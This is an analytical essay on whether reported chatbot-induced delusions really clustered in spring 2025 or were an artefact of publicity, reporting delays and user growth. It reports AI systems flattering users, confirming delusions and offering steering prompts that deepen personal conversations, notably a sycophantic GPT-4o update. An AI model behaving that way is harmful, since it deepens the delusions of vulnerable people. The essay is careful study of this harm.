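Publicity and the timing of the main survey could have produced much of the pattern in the survey's onset dates, even if the same number of people became deluded every month. But they cannot explain the emails, complaints and posts that people wrote in March and April 2025, before the first press stories about chatbot delusions.

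Even if chatbots had been feeding delusions at a steady rate since 2023, reported cases could still have clustered in spring 2025. A woman whose husband broke down in 2024 would probably have blamed stress, drugs or mania, because nobody had yet suggested that a chatbot could be the cause. In mid-2025 the press gave the problem a name and a support group opened a form for reporting it. The people most likely to recognise themselves were those still in a spiral or just out of one, and most of those spirals would have begun that spring.

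At least two known cases came to light after people saw news coverage of Allan Brooks. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes how "James" was still trying to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks in the New York Times and realised the same thing had happened to him. Chad Nicholls had a similar shock while watching Brooks on CNN, according to Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*. If those stories had run a year earlier, they might have brought forward people whose spirals began in spring 2024.

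### How the cases came to light

The search for cases started early. Patriquin reports that Etienne Brisson launched the Human Line Project at the end of March 2025, while his relative was still in hospital. He sent questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about AI delusions, mostly on Reddit. In the first week he wrote to about 25 people and got around ten replies, six of which described a death or a hospital stay.

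The date of that first week is unclear. Dupré says Brisson founded the group in the summer. Brooks, whose spiral began in May, received a questionnaire, so at least some questionnaires went out after the press had begun covering the subject.

The press found the story in a Reddit thread called "Chatgpt induced psychosis." A 27-year-old teacher had started it about her partner, who believed that ChatGPT gave him the answers to the universe. Rolling Stone reported on May 4, in an article quoted by Mind Matters, that the replies were full of similar stories. Other outlets soon picked it up, including Futurism, in Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*. The New York Times published *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) on June 13. It featured Eugene Torres, the Manhattan accountant whose conversations about living in a simulation had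 begun only in May.

The first research also drew on these articles. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) describes an early paper by Morrin and colleagues that took 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025. All 17 cases must have begun by the end of June, regardless of how many people became deluded later.

ChatGPT itself prompted some reports. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* reports that the chatbot repeatedly told people in distress to email Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter. Only people still talking to ChatGPT could get that advice, so the reports it prompted were more likely to involve current cases than old ones.

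The responses that Morrin and colleagues analysed began to arrive on August 7. Two weeks later, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025) reported that stories labelled "AI psychosis" had gone viral in the preceding weeks. The support group grew from about two dozen active members in July to nearly 200 by late 2025. In November, the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, one of them for Brooks. By the end of that month, the Human Line Project had documented more than 240 cases, and it continued to collect responses for the study until February 2, 2026.

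### What happens when a risk becomes news

Drug-safety researchers call this problem stimulated reporting. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) define it in *Stimulated Reporting* as a large increase in reports after a public warning, and note that support groups and lawsuits can have the same effect. Guidance from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also lists press coverage as a possible cause.

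In New Zealand, news coverage increased reports of a drug's side effects. In 2017, the government's drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie counted the side effects that patients and doctors reported afterwards (*The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, 2020). Before any coverage, there were 6 reports a month. Newspaper stories in early 2018 raised the average to about 26, and after a lull, four television news items between September and November raised it to 79. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from less than one a month to 24.

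Anyone looking only at the report dates might have searched for a change in the drug in September 2018, but the switch had happened the year before.

A visible product change can attract reports even if it is harmless. After the maker of a thyroid drug sold in New Zealand changed the drug's inactive ingredients, reports of side effects rose from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months, according to *The Nocebo Effect*. Patients in France reported about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017 during a similar crisis over a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites researchers who found no pharmacological reason for the increase. ChatGPT users who noticed a change in its tone or memory in April 2025 could likewise have blamed that change for problems they reported.

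MacKrill and colleagues attribute much of the New Zealand increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a drug to harm them notice or develop symptoms. The comparison with drugs is limited because a news story is much less likely to convince readers that they have discovered new physics. But stories about "awakened" chatbots could lead some people to try to awaken their own.

Publicity doesn't always increase reports either. Hoffman and colleagues compared reports before and after US drug warnings, then did the same for "sham" warning dates set five quarters earlier. For the 43 drugs with a usable comparison, reports rose by at least half after seven of the real warnings and after seven of the sham ones. Estimating the size of any wave of ChatGPT reports therefore requires evidence about ChatGPT itself.

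### How a reporting wave can distort onset dates

Survey respondents were asked when the harm happened, so a rush of reports in August doesn't by itself make the delusions appear to have begun in April. A false cluster would require some link between when people reported the harm and when they said it started, and three such links are plausible.

People with older episodes may not come forward. Morrin and colleagues found that symptoms lasted a median of four months among the 84 reports to the Human Line Project that gave a duration. A four-month episode that began in April 2025 would have been ending as the survey opened, while one that began in April 2024 would have ended a year earlier. The person might have wanted to forget that earlier episode, or might never have connected it with a chatbot. Symptoms were ongoing in 30 of the 185 reports.

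People may also misremember when a spiral began. Many spirals have no clear first day, and a man who knows only that his wife changed "early in the year" might settle on April after reading that OpenAI changed ChatGPT then. Such errors would raise April's count and lower those of the surrounding months without changing the total. No study seems to have measured how often this happened.

Finally, some recent cases are missing because of right truncation. Someone who became deluded in December 2025 might still have been deluded when the survey closed on February 2, and their family might not yet have understood what was wrong.

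### A survey that finds a false peak

A simple model shows how strong these effects can be. Suppose 100 people become deluded every month from January 2024 to January 2026, and nothing OpenAI does makes any difference. Each case takes some time to become ready to report, meaning that the person or a relative has recognised the problem and is willing to describe it. The assumed delays are:

| Months from onset until ready to report | Share of cases |
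|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 6 | 14% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 9 | 6% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 11 | 3% |
| 12 | 2% |
| Never | 5% |

These delays are invented, but a typical delay of five months is plausible if people tend to report near the end of an episode that lasts about four months.

The survey is open from August 2025 through January 2026, and people who become ready while it is open respond. In the first version of the model, people who became ready before August never respond. In the second, half of them respond once the survey opens.

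For people whose delusions began in May 2025, the survey is open from three to eight months after onset, so it includes 72 of the 100. For those whose delusions began in November 2025, it closes two months after onset and includes only 8. For those whose delusions began in October 2024, it opens ten months after onset and includes 9.

| Onset | True cases | Reports if older cases stay silent | Reports if half of them come forward |
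|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 600 | 0 | 285 |
| July–September 2024 | 300 | 7 | 146 |
| October–December 2024 | 300 | 47 | 166 |
| January–March 2025 | 300 | 136 | 207 |
| April–June 2025 | 300 | 210 | 224 |
| July–September 2025 | 300 | 142 | 142 |
| October–December 2025 | 300 | 28 | 28 |

If older cases go unreported, 62% of the reports give an onset between April and September 2025, although only a quarter of the true cases began then. Morrin and colleagues describe their dates as "largely concentrated" in those two quarters, which would fit this result well. The peak comes in May, about five months before the middle of the survey period, because five months is the typical delay.

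The result depends heavily on how many older cases go unreported. The two quarters' share of reports falls below half once about one in nine older cases is reported. If half are reported, the share is only 31%, and the spring of 2025 has barely more reports than the winter before it.

The result also depends on the length of the delays. If every delay were four months longer, the peak would move to January 2025 and the two quarters would contain 19% of the reports. If everyone became ready to report within one to three months, the peak would run from July to October. A false peak in late spring requires a typical delay of around five months, and no published figure exists for the actual delay.

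In the model, monthly reports rise and fall smoothly, with 58 for March and 68 for April. If true cases had doubled at the start of April and stayed at that level, April would have 136. Scaled to the 86 dated reports in the real survey, the model gives about 9 reports for March and 10 for April without a doubling, and about 5 and 12 with one. The difference between the two scenarios is small enough that chance could easily hide it.

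Faulty memory could also produce this pattern. If a third of the people whose delusions began in March said April instead, the steady model would give 39 reports for March and 87 for April, nearly the same ratio as a real doubling would produce.

Comparing early and late responses would be a better test. In the steady model, the most common onset month depends on when people respond. It is March for people who respond in August and August for people who respond in January. A real cluster in the spring should shift the reported onsets in both groups towards the same months. Morrin and colleagues did not publish this comparison, which would require only the date of each response and the onset date it gives.

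### Lawsuits as a source of cases

Reports linked to lawsuits can make up most of a collection. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes an analysis of 27,918 US reports about metoclopramide, a stomach drug, in which 65% were linked to litigation. The officials who did the analysis warned that advocacy groups can also have a significant influence.

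The Human Line Project, an advocacy group, refers people to lawyers and journalists. It put Brooks in touch with the lawyers who later sued OpenAI on his behalf. The same person can therefore appear in its files, in the newspapers and in court.

Litigation also gives people a reason to name a particular product change. It is hard to prove that ChatGPT is harmful in general, but plaintiffs who claim they became ill soon after OpenAI released a defective update on a known date can point to a decision the company could have made differently. Lawyers therefore have reason to ask their clients about April 2025, and a client who only vaguely remembers when the problem started may come to agree that it was April.

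But the lawsuits came too late to explain much of the cluster. Lawyers filed the seven cases in November, when the survey had been open for about three months and the press had been describing a spring wave since May. The lawsuits could have influenced the later survey responses, but not the earlier ones unless people were already talking to lawyers.

Research on lawyers' advertising also suggests a smaller role for publicity. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (Tippett and Chen, 2020) studied 412,901 reports about drugs featured in television advertisements for injury lawsuits. According to Schachtman Law's *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting*, the reports were associated with government safety actions and Google searches but not with the advertising. People may search for a drug because it has harmed them, so the link with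 searches doesn't prove that publicity caused the reports.

### The moral-panic argument

The affair also resembles a moral panic, in which alarm about a threat grows well beyond the evidence. A product as popular as ChatGPT will have some users who become psychotic for unrelated reasons. Stories about technology corrupting people get far more attention than stories about people a chatbot has helped. Campaigners who want to pause AI development and therapists who fear losing clients to chatbots also have a motive to spread the alarming stories.

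A moral panic can still form around a real fault. OpenAI withdrew the April 25 update because it was sycophantic, and users complained of empty praise from the version that replaced it. GPT-4o could have flattered people dangerously while journalists made the resulting delusions seem more common than they were. The moral-panic argument is a good reason to distrust the number of stories, but we can learn little from it about how the model behaved, and it cannot explain cases that came before the publicity.

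### Records from before the coverage

The best argument against the reporting-wave explanation is that publicity cannot change when an old message was sent. The March 2025 emails to OpenAI's leaders (which The Star describes), the mother's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, and the hospital stay of Brisson's relative all have dates that don't depend on what anyone remembered in August.

The teacher's story is nearly as good evidence. In the passage that FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) reproduces, she said her partner had become captivated by ChatGPT in four or five weeks. Rolling Stone published her account on May 4, so the change must have begun by about April 6. She was recalling the previous few weeks and had not yet picked up a date from any article about chatbot delusions.

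These records can't show how unusual the spring was, because a steady rate of cases would also have produced a handful early on. The evidence for a surge comes mainly from the Reddit posts described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. Lopez saw these posts multiply about a month before the Rolling Stone article, so press coverage of chatbot delusions can't have prompted them. Faulty memory can't have changed the dates of those posts either.

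Missing older cases are a greater problem for Lopez's survey. Someone who "awakened" a chatbot in 2024 may have had no forum to post in, or may have deleted the account before Lopez looked for it. A reader commenting on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* disputed her claim that almost no such cases existed before 2025. The seed prompts that users shared could also have spread the personas without press coverage.

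The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied also have timestamps that don't depend on anyone's memory, but people with older episodes may be missing from this sample too.

The Vanderbilt hospital search is less likely to have missed older cases, because it covered notes back to December 2022 and didn't rely on patients coming forward. But psychiatrists who had read about "AI psychosis" in the summer of 2025 were probably more likely to ask about chatbots, and the published totals don't include a separate count for spring 2025.

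Right truncation barely affects the evidence for a spring rise. In the model, 86 of every 100 people whose delusions began in April 2025 were ready to report by the end of January. The evidence for the later decline is much weaker. If older cases go unreported, a model in which the same number of people become deluded each month still shows reports falling from 72 for May to 8 for November.

The dated records are therefore consistent with a real increase in the spring, especially the posts that Lopez found. They don't show what caused any increase, since a sudden influx of new ChatGPT users could have produced the same pattern of emails and Reddit posts.

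## Could the growth of ChatGPT's use explain the cluster?

Growth could explain much of the quarterly pattern in the survey's onset dates, because the number of people using ChatGPT each week more than doubled during 2025. It is a poor explanation for a sharp rise within a few weeks of April. A shift towards more personal conversations would make the expected rise in cases steeper, but ChatGPT itself probably encouraged part of that shift.

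### From 300 million to 900 million weekly users

ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in February 2025, up from 300 million in December, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI reported about 500 million at the end of March. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the number at 700 million by that summer. Kirgis and colleagues note that Altman reported 800 million in early October. OpenAI announced more than 900 million on February 27, 2026.

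These are round numbers from a company that benefits from announcing growth, and some of its statements conflict. In April 2025, Altman suggested that the user base had doubled in a few weeks. Doubling February's figure would have meant 800 million users, but he did not report that total until October, so he was probably speaking loosely.

ChatGPT's use did surge that spring, but the surge came so soon after a new version of GPT-4o that their effects are hard to separate. In the last week of March, OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT, and people used it to redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. On Monday, March 31, ChatGPT gained a million users in an hour, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Issues with new sign ups* describes an "unprecedented surge in demand" that disrupted registration and logins from March 30 to April 1. The new version of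 GPT-4o, dated March 27, was then only a few days old, and Lopez saw AI personas multiply on Reddit at the start of April.

Most of these newcomers were unlikely to fall into a delusional spiral, at least at first. The Decoder reports that 130 million people made more than 700 million images in the first week, and turning a family photograph into a cartoon is very different from spending weeks on a theory of physics. It also reports that India was an important source of growth, but only 3 of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed came from Asia, compared with 127 from North America. The Canadian support group that collected those reports would have missed many Indian cases, so a surge of users in India could have added few reports to its collection.

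New users also tend to use ChatGPT more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026 sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. If people who joined in March 2025 behaved similarly, their heaviest use would have come around September, too late to explain a rise in cases in April.

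Most of the known cases involve people who were using ChatGPT before the image generator existed. Brooks, Irwin and Small had all started well before then, as had at least half of the people who told the Human Line Project how long they had used a chatbot. A quarter of that group reported five months or less, so it may include some newcomers, but they were apparently a minority.

The image generator could still have affected existing users. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a post on an economics blog, points to a spike around March and April 2025 in a chart of usage by sign-up date. Some existing users may have come back to make a picture and then started chatting with ChatGPT. But a more engaging version of GPT-4o could have produced the same spike.

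### Psychotic episodes that would have happened anyway

With so many users, some will become psychotic during a period of ChatGPT use purely by coincidence. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies from many countries and estimated about 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year. Multiplying that rate by the number of weekly users gives the base rate for each date:

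| Date | Weekly users | First episodes expected per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 300 million | 6,800 |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 9,000 |
| Late March 2025 | 500 million | 11,300 |
| July 2025 | 700 million | 15,800 |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 18,000 |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 20,300 |

From April to September 2025, ChatGPT averaged about 650 million weekly users, among whom we would expect roughly 88,000 coincidental episodes. Morrin's raters found delusions clearly present in 102 reports, across all chatbots and all periods. Even if all 102 described ChatGPT users who fell ill in those six months, there would be about 860 coincidental episodes for each report.

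Many weekly users only ask for something like a recipe, so the more relevant group is people who talk to ChatGPT for hours. If they make up one in 200 weekly users and have the ordinary risk of psychosis, about 440 of them would have had a first episode in those six months. A support group could therefore collect a hundred reports even if ChatGPT had caused none of the cases.

By the same calculation, 5,000 additional psychotic episodes caused by ChatGPT between April and September would have raised the total among its users by only 6%, so harm on that scale could go unnoticed. A support group that learned of one in 50 of these episodes would have 100 reports. The number of reports is therefore consistent with both no harm and thousands of cases caused by ChatGPT, because nobody knows what fraction of such cases, or of episodes that would have happened anyway, gets reported.

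The incidence figure is only a rough guide to the reported cases. It covers people diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, but someone like Brooks can hold a false belief for weeks without being diagnosed with one. It also leaves out relapses, which can happen for many reasons, and 11 of the 185 reports mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder.

The content of a delusion also does not show whether the chatbot caused it. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme, appearing in 47 of the 102 reports with delusions, but a person who was becoming psychotic anyway and talked to ChatGPT every day might well include it in the delusion. Comparing heavy users with people who rarely use chatbots, matched for age, earlier illness and drug use, would provide better evidence. Researchers would still need to establish whether the heavy use or the illness came first, because people who are becoming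 ill may start to use ChatGPT more.

### If the risk per user never changed

If the risk per user stayed constant, cases would rise in proportion to the number of users. The table below shows estimates of average weekly users in each quarter, based on OpenAI's announcements, and the number of cases expected at constant risk, scaled so that January to March 2025 equals 100. The last column estimates how many of those cases a survey like the Human Line Project's would collect. It uses the earlier model's invented reporting delays and its assumption that people whose cases were ready to report before August 2025 never come forward.

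| Onset | Weekly users | Cases at constant risk | Reports collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 300 million | 75 | 12 |
| January–March 2025 | 400 million | 100 | 45 |
| April–June 2025 | 575 million | 144 | 101 |
| July–September 2025 | 725 million | 181 | 86 |
| October–December 2025 | 830 million | 208 | 19 |

With a constant risk, the true number of cases rises in every quarter and is highest at the end of the year. Reported onsets peaked in the second and third quarters instead, but this may still be consistent with a constant risk, because right truncation (the absence of cases not yet reported) would have removed most cases from the final months. The reports in the last column peak in the spring, and 71% fall between April and September. If half of the older cases come forward, the April–September share is still about 60%.

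Together, growth in ChatGPT's use and the timing of the survey can therefore produce the reported quarterly pattern, even if no version of GPT-4o was more dangerous than another. The two combined are a stronger rival explanation than either alone, because they depend less on older cases going unreported.

The Vanderbilt hospital records are also roughly compatible with a constant risk per user. They contain about four times as many chatbot cases per month after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 as before it. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and weekly users probably averaged five or six times that from May 2024 to April 2026. The match could be accidental, because use in Nashville may have grown more slowly than use worldwide, and doctors became more alert to such cases. But growth in use could explain the hospital's published totals even if GPT-4o was no riskier than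 the model before it.

A constant risk per user explains a sudden change much less well. Weekly users rose by about a quarter between February and the end of March, and perhaps 10–15% from mid-March to mid-April. Lopez describes a move from a few scattered examples to a surge within weeks. Even allowing for her informal counting, if cases had only grown in step with users, the increase would have been hard to notice on Reddit. Growth also can't easily explain why she found almost nothing before January 2025, though ChatGPT already had 300 million weekly users by then.

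ChatGPT use probably grew more slowly in North America, where many of the reports come from, than it did worldwide. OpenAI found that by May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. If so, the expected rise in reports is smaller than one calculated from global totals.

The months after September 2025 are the best test of whether growth in use explains the cluster. If the risk per user stayed constant as use grew, a survey taken after people have had time to report should find more onsets in the last quarter of 2025 than in the summer. If it finds fewer, either the risk per user fell or people became less willing to report.

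### More personal conversations

A better version of the growth argument is that people began to use ChatGPT in riskier ways. If the danger comes from long, personal conversations, and these became more common, cases could have grown much faster than the user base. User counts wouldn't show this change because they include someone who asks for one recipe a week and someone who confides in ChatGPT every night equally.

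The main evidence comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and academic economists that used automated classifiers to sort a sample of consumer messages by topic and purpose. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% in June 2025. The total also grew quickly, so the number of non-work messages increased about eightfold, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*.

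If cases had grown in proportion to non-work messages, they would also have risen eightfold in a year, or about 19% a month and 68% a quarter at a steady pace. An increase of that size could easily look like an outbreak to doctors and journalists hearing about such cases for the first time. But it would not produce a jump in the first days of April unless non-work use jumped then too.

"Non-work" includes much harmless activity, such as homework, travel plans and cartoon portraits. In the study, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games or role-play made up 0.4%. A United Nations University article that cites these figures calls the idea of ChatGPT as a therapist and companion a myth. But ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025, and 1.9% of that is nearly 48 million. A delusional spiral could also be counted in another category. Brooks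 began with a question about pi, which a classifier would probably label as learning or seeking information.

Part of the shift came from pictures. The share of messages about images and other media rose from 2% to over 7%, an increase that eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) links to the image generator. If most of those pictures were for fun, this increase accounts for about five of the roughly 17 points by which the non-work share grew.

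The move away from work also continued after the reported cases peaked. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes OpenAI data from 100,000 conversations in which work messages on consumer accounts declined steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. A steady trend does not easily explain a sudden rise in cases in April or a real fall in the autumn. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also found that personal conversations became a larger share of the total. But the split between work and other use had barely changed since mid-2024 in three of the four countries, including India, where the image generator attracted so many people.

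In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) followed the same people over time. This can show whether individuals changed their habits, which total messages by topic can't distinguish from different people joining. They paid 300 users, half of them American, to request their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and donate them. The collection contains 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026, and the average user's history spans almost two years. They used GPT-4o to label the conversations by topic and by the role ChatGPT played.

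Over the period, users discussed health and mental health more, disclosed more kinds of personal information and more often treated ChatGPT as a companion. These companion conversations also became longer. Conversations with GPT-4o were 33% more likely to be about health and 19% more likely to be about mental health than those with the older GPT-3.5.

ChatGPT also changed, presenting itself in human terms about twice as often by the end. Users went from following at least one of its suggestions about what to do next in about 11% of conversations to almost 50%, with a clear increase after GPT-4o arrived.

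These changes make it hard to treat the kind of use and the model as separate explanations. Suppose a user asks about a strange dream, and ChatGPT answers and then offers to look for a pattern in earlier dreams. If the user accepts, the conversation becomes longer and more personal, and a usage study will count this as a change in what people want from ChatGPT, even though the model made the offer. Greater trust and familiarity probably matter too, but Karnam and colleagues cannot separate their effects from the model's, since nobody assigned people to different models.

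The study also provides little evidence about the spring of 2025 in particular, because its comparison by model groups all versions of GPT-4o together. The volunteers had all used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and held at least 100 conversations, so they resemble the people in the reported cases more than the average user does. But very few psychotic episodes would be expected among 300 people.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, could help show whether the kind of use changed when the cases rose. It includes the share of messages that express feelings or views without asking for anything, a category that made up 11% of use in the 2025 study. A jump in that share in April 2025 would suggest that the kind of use did change then, while a smooth trend would count against it.

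### A similar rise on Claude

Conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, are a useful comparison because no change to GPT-4o could have altered Claude's replies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a conversation might lead a person to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways they would later regret. They call this "disempowerment potential". They call the risk to beliefs "reality distortion", and its most severe form includes confirming a delusion.

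Anthropic keeps conversations longer when users rate them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers drew 563,612 of these rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, about 42,857 from each month except the last, which was incomplete. One Claude model removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and another graded the rest. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of human labels on a four-level scale.

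All the main measures rose over the period, sharply around June 2025. The share of conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential stayed below 10%. Mild reality distortion reached about 5% by November, and signs that the user was moderately vulnerable, such as acute distress or a major upheaval, reached about 4%.

The researchers also counted conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude. These rose from June, reached about 1% of the sample (some 430 conversations) in August, and then partly declined. This timing is close to that of the Human Line Project onsets, and the decline can't be due to people taking months to come forward, because each conversation is dated.

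Growth in Claude's use does not explain the increase either. The researchers sampled the same number of conversations each month, so more users alone would not raise the percentage. Something changed in Claude's replies, in what people discussed with it, or in who chose to rate their conversations.

The rates rose partly because mental health, relationships and the other high-risk subjects made up a growing share of the rated conversations, while software development's share shrank. But the rates also rose within the high-risk subjects, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase.

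The pattern suggests that at least some of the cause lay outside GPT-4o. People may have become more willing to confide in chatbots, or more likely to accept their answers. The "seed" prompts that spread on Reddit could also have produced the same spiritual personas in Claude. If such changes affected users of every chatbot, ChatGPT users would have had more spirals in 2025 even without a more sycophantic model.

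Two new models also prevent a firm conclusion. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in late May, just before the sharpest increase, so Claude may have had a model problem of its own. Tests of Sonnet 4 have given conflicting results on this. Sharma and colleagues point out that the rise took several months. A new model that simply behaved worse should have caused a more abrupt change, but it could also have gradually attracted different users.

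The people giving ratings were probably changing too. Thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% of the total in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, which would fit a decline in complaints about basic errors. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations were harmful and 300 were complaints about wrong answers. If a better model eliminated 200 of the complaints, the harmful share would rise from 3% to 3.75% with no increase in harmful conversations. This could also happen within a single topic such as health, so the rise within high-risk topics does not rule out this explanation.

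Harmful conversations were also more likely than average to get a thumbs-up, so these data may over-represent them. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from December 2025, severe reality distortion potential appeared in about one in 1,300 (0.076%). That sample covers a single week, so it can't show a trend.

### What psychiatric records could detect

Reports and chat ratings both depend on who comes forward or clicks. If ChatGPT caused many new psychotic illnesses in 2025, some should appear in records of everyone who receives psychiatric care. No published series of admissions or first episodes of psychosis appears to test this for spring 2025.

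The Danish patient records come closest. PsyPost reports that they include more than ten million notes, written between September 2022 and June 2025 by staff at the psychiatric services of a region with about 1.4 million residents. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. This method can find patients whom a chatbot may have harmed, but it can't show whether more people became psychotic than usual.

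Mentions of harmful chatbot use would also increase if more patients used chatbots, even if the risk to each user stayed the same. Healthcare in Europe quotes Østergaard as calling the identified cases "the tip of the iceberg" because staff do not write down every case. The quarterly share of harmed patients who used chatbots would be more informative, but measuring it would require doctors to ask every patient about chatbots in the same way.

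Counting all first episodes would avoid relying on what doctors write down, but a region of this size is too small to reveal a moderate effect. At 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year, the region would have about 95 each quarter, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about ten. If a fifth of residents used ChatGPT every week, they would account for about 19 of the 95 cases. If ChatGPT doubled their risk, the quarterly total would rise to 114, which is only just enough to distinguish from chance in a single quarter.

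Among the roughly 340 million people in the United States, there would be about 23,000 first episodes a quarter, and chance would typically move the total by only about 150. A few hundred extra cases could therefore be detectable in principle. But the country has no national register of first episodes, and changes in access to care, drug use or how hospitals record diagnoses could easily shift the count by more than a few hundred. Even with a complete register, researchers would need to know who used ChatGPT, and how heavily, before they could attribute an increase to it.

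## Did cases fall after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o?

It is unclear whether new cases fell. ChatGPT's replies to deluded users improved, but the best-documented improvement came in October 2025, two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Reports of cases kept arriving at about the same rate until at least April 2026, so new cases probably didn't stop. They could still have fallen moderately without the drop being visible in the figures.

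### What a fall, a plateau or a rise would mean

If GPT-4o caused most of the cluster, new cases should have fallen after GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. The fall should have been clearest among free users, who permanently lost access to GPT-4o that day. Paying users could use it again from August 12 until OpenAI retired it on February 13, 2026.

ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025 to 900 million in February 2026. If the risk per user had stayed constant, monthly cases would have risen by about 29%. If monthly cases stayed flat instead, the risk per user fell by about 22%. A rise of well over 29% would be strong evidence against GPT-4o as the main cause, unless people had become more willing to report cases.

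A fall in cases after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o would support the view that GPT-4o contributed to them, but would not prove it, because other changes could also have reduced cases. By August, the press had warned people about chatbot delusions, and "awakened" personas may already have been losing popularity on Reddit. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

Even if GPT-4o had a large effect, cases might not have dropped suddenly when GPT-5 replaced it. Some delusional spirals began before the switch and continued after it, including the six-month one that Chad Nicholls described to CBS News.

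A safer model might also make episodes milder without preventing them. Lee (2026) reports in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* that researchers in the Vanderbilt hospital study judged that the chatbot had amplified existing distorted thinking in 18 of the 28 patients and had set off symptoms in only three. If that pattern is typical, replacing GPT-4o could have helped many people while barely changing the number of new psychotic episodes.

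### The people who kept GPT-4o

In January 2026, OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 800,000 to 900,000 people if the percentage refers to weekly users. The share was probably higher in autumn 2025, but no figure for those months seems to exist.

Some of these people wanted GPT-4o for creative work, and others preferred its warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes users revolting against the retirement, partly because they found the newer model cold. An Observer investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *AI Psychosis* (2026), reports that some held a funeral for GPT-4o. The users most attached to GPT-4o were therefore the most likely to keep using it.

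This self-selection makes the later months hard to interpret. For example, if the most attached users had ten times the ordinary risk of delusion on any chatbot, and GPT-4o tripled that risk, the people who kept GPT-4o would have 30 times the ordinary risk, although the model caused only a threefold increase.

The February retirement would barely affect the total in this example. Among a million users, the 1,000 who kept GPT-4o would account for 0.6 of about 20.6 cases a month. Moving them to a safer model would prevent 0.4 cases a month, a 2% drop that would be too small to detect. The August switch is a much better test because it changed the model for nearly everyone.

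By October 2025, OpenAI had also reduced the exposure of the people who stayed, by moving their sensitive conversations to safer models.

### The 0.07% figure

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people.

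OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and used a system to flag them. It acknowledged that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. Because the signs are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make up much of the total. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms would account for 0.05% of users, more than two-thirds of the total OpenAI reported. The Pulitzer Center article reports that the members of OpenAI's own council on well-being do not know how it arrived at the figure.

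No comparable figure from before August 2025 appears to exist. OpenAI's safety team analysed the sample after the release of GPT-5, according to the New York Times investigation. In the spring, the company was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. The 0.07% could therefore be well below or well above the spring rate.

The figure also includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, so it is not an estimate of the harm ChatGPT caused.

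### When the replies improved

In the same post, OpenAI also said that replies falling short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations had become 65% less common. The baseline, given in a footnote, was the August 15 version of GPT-5, so the figure measures the effect of the October 3 update and not of the August switch from GPT-4o.

The difference from GPT-4o was smaller. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesired replies from the October GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, in a sample of 677. Across all the topics they rated, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

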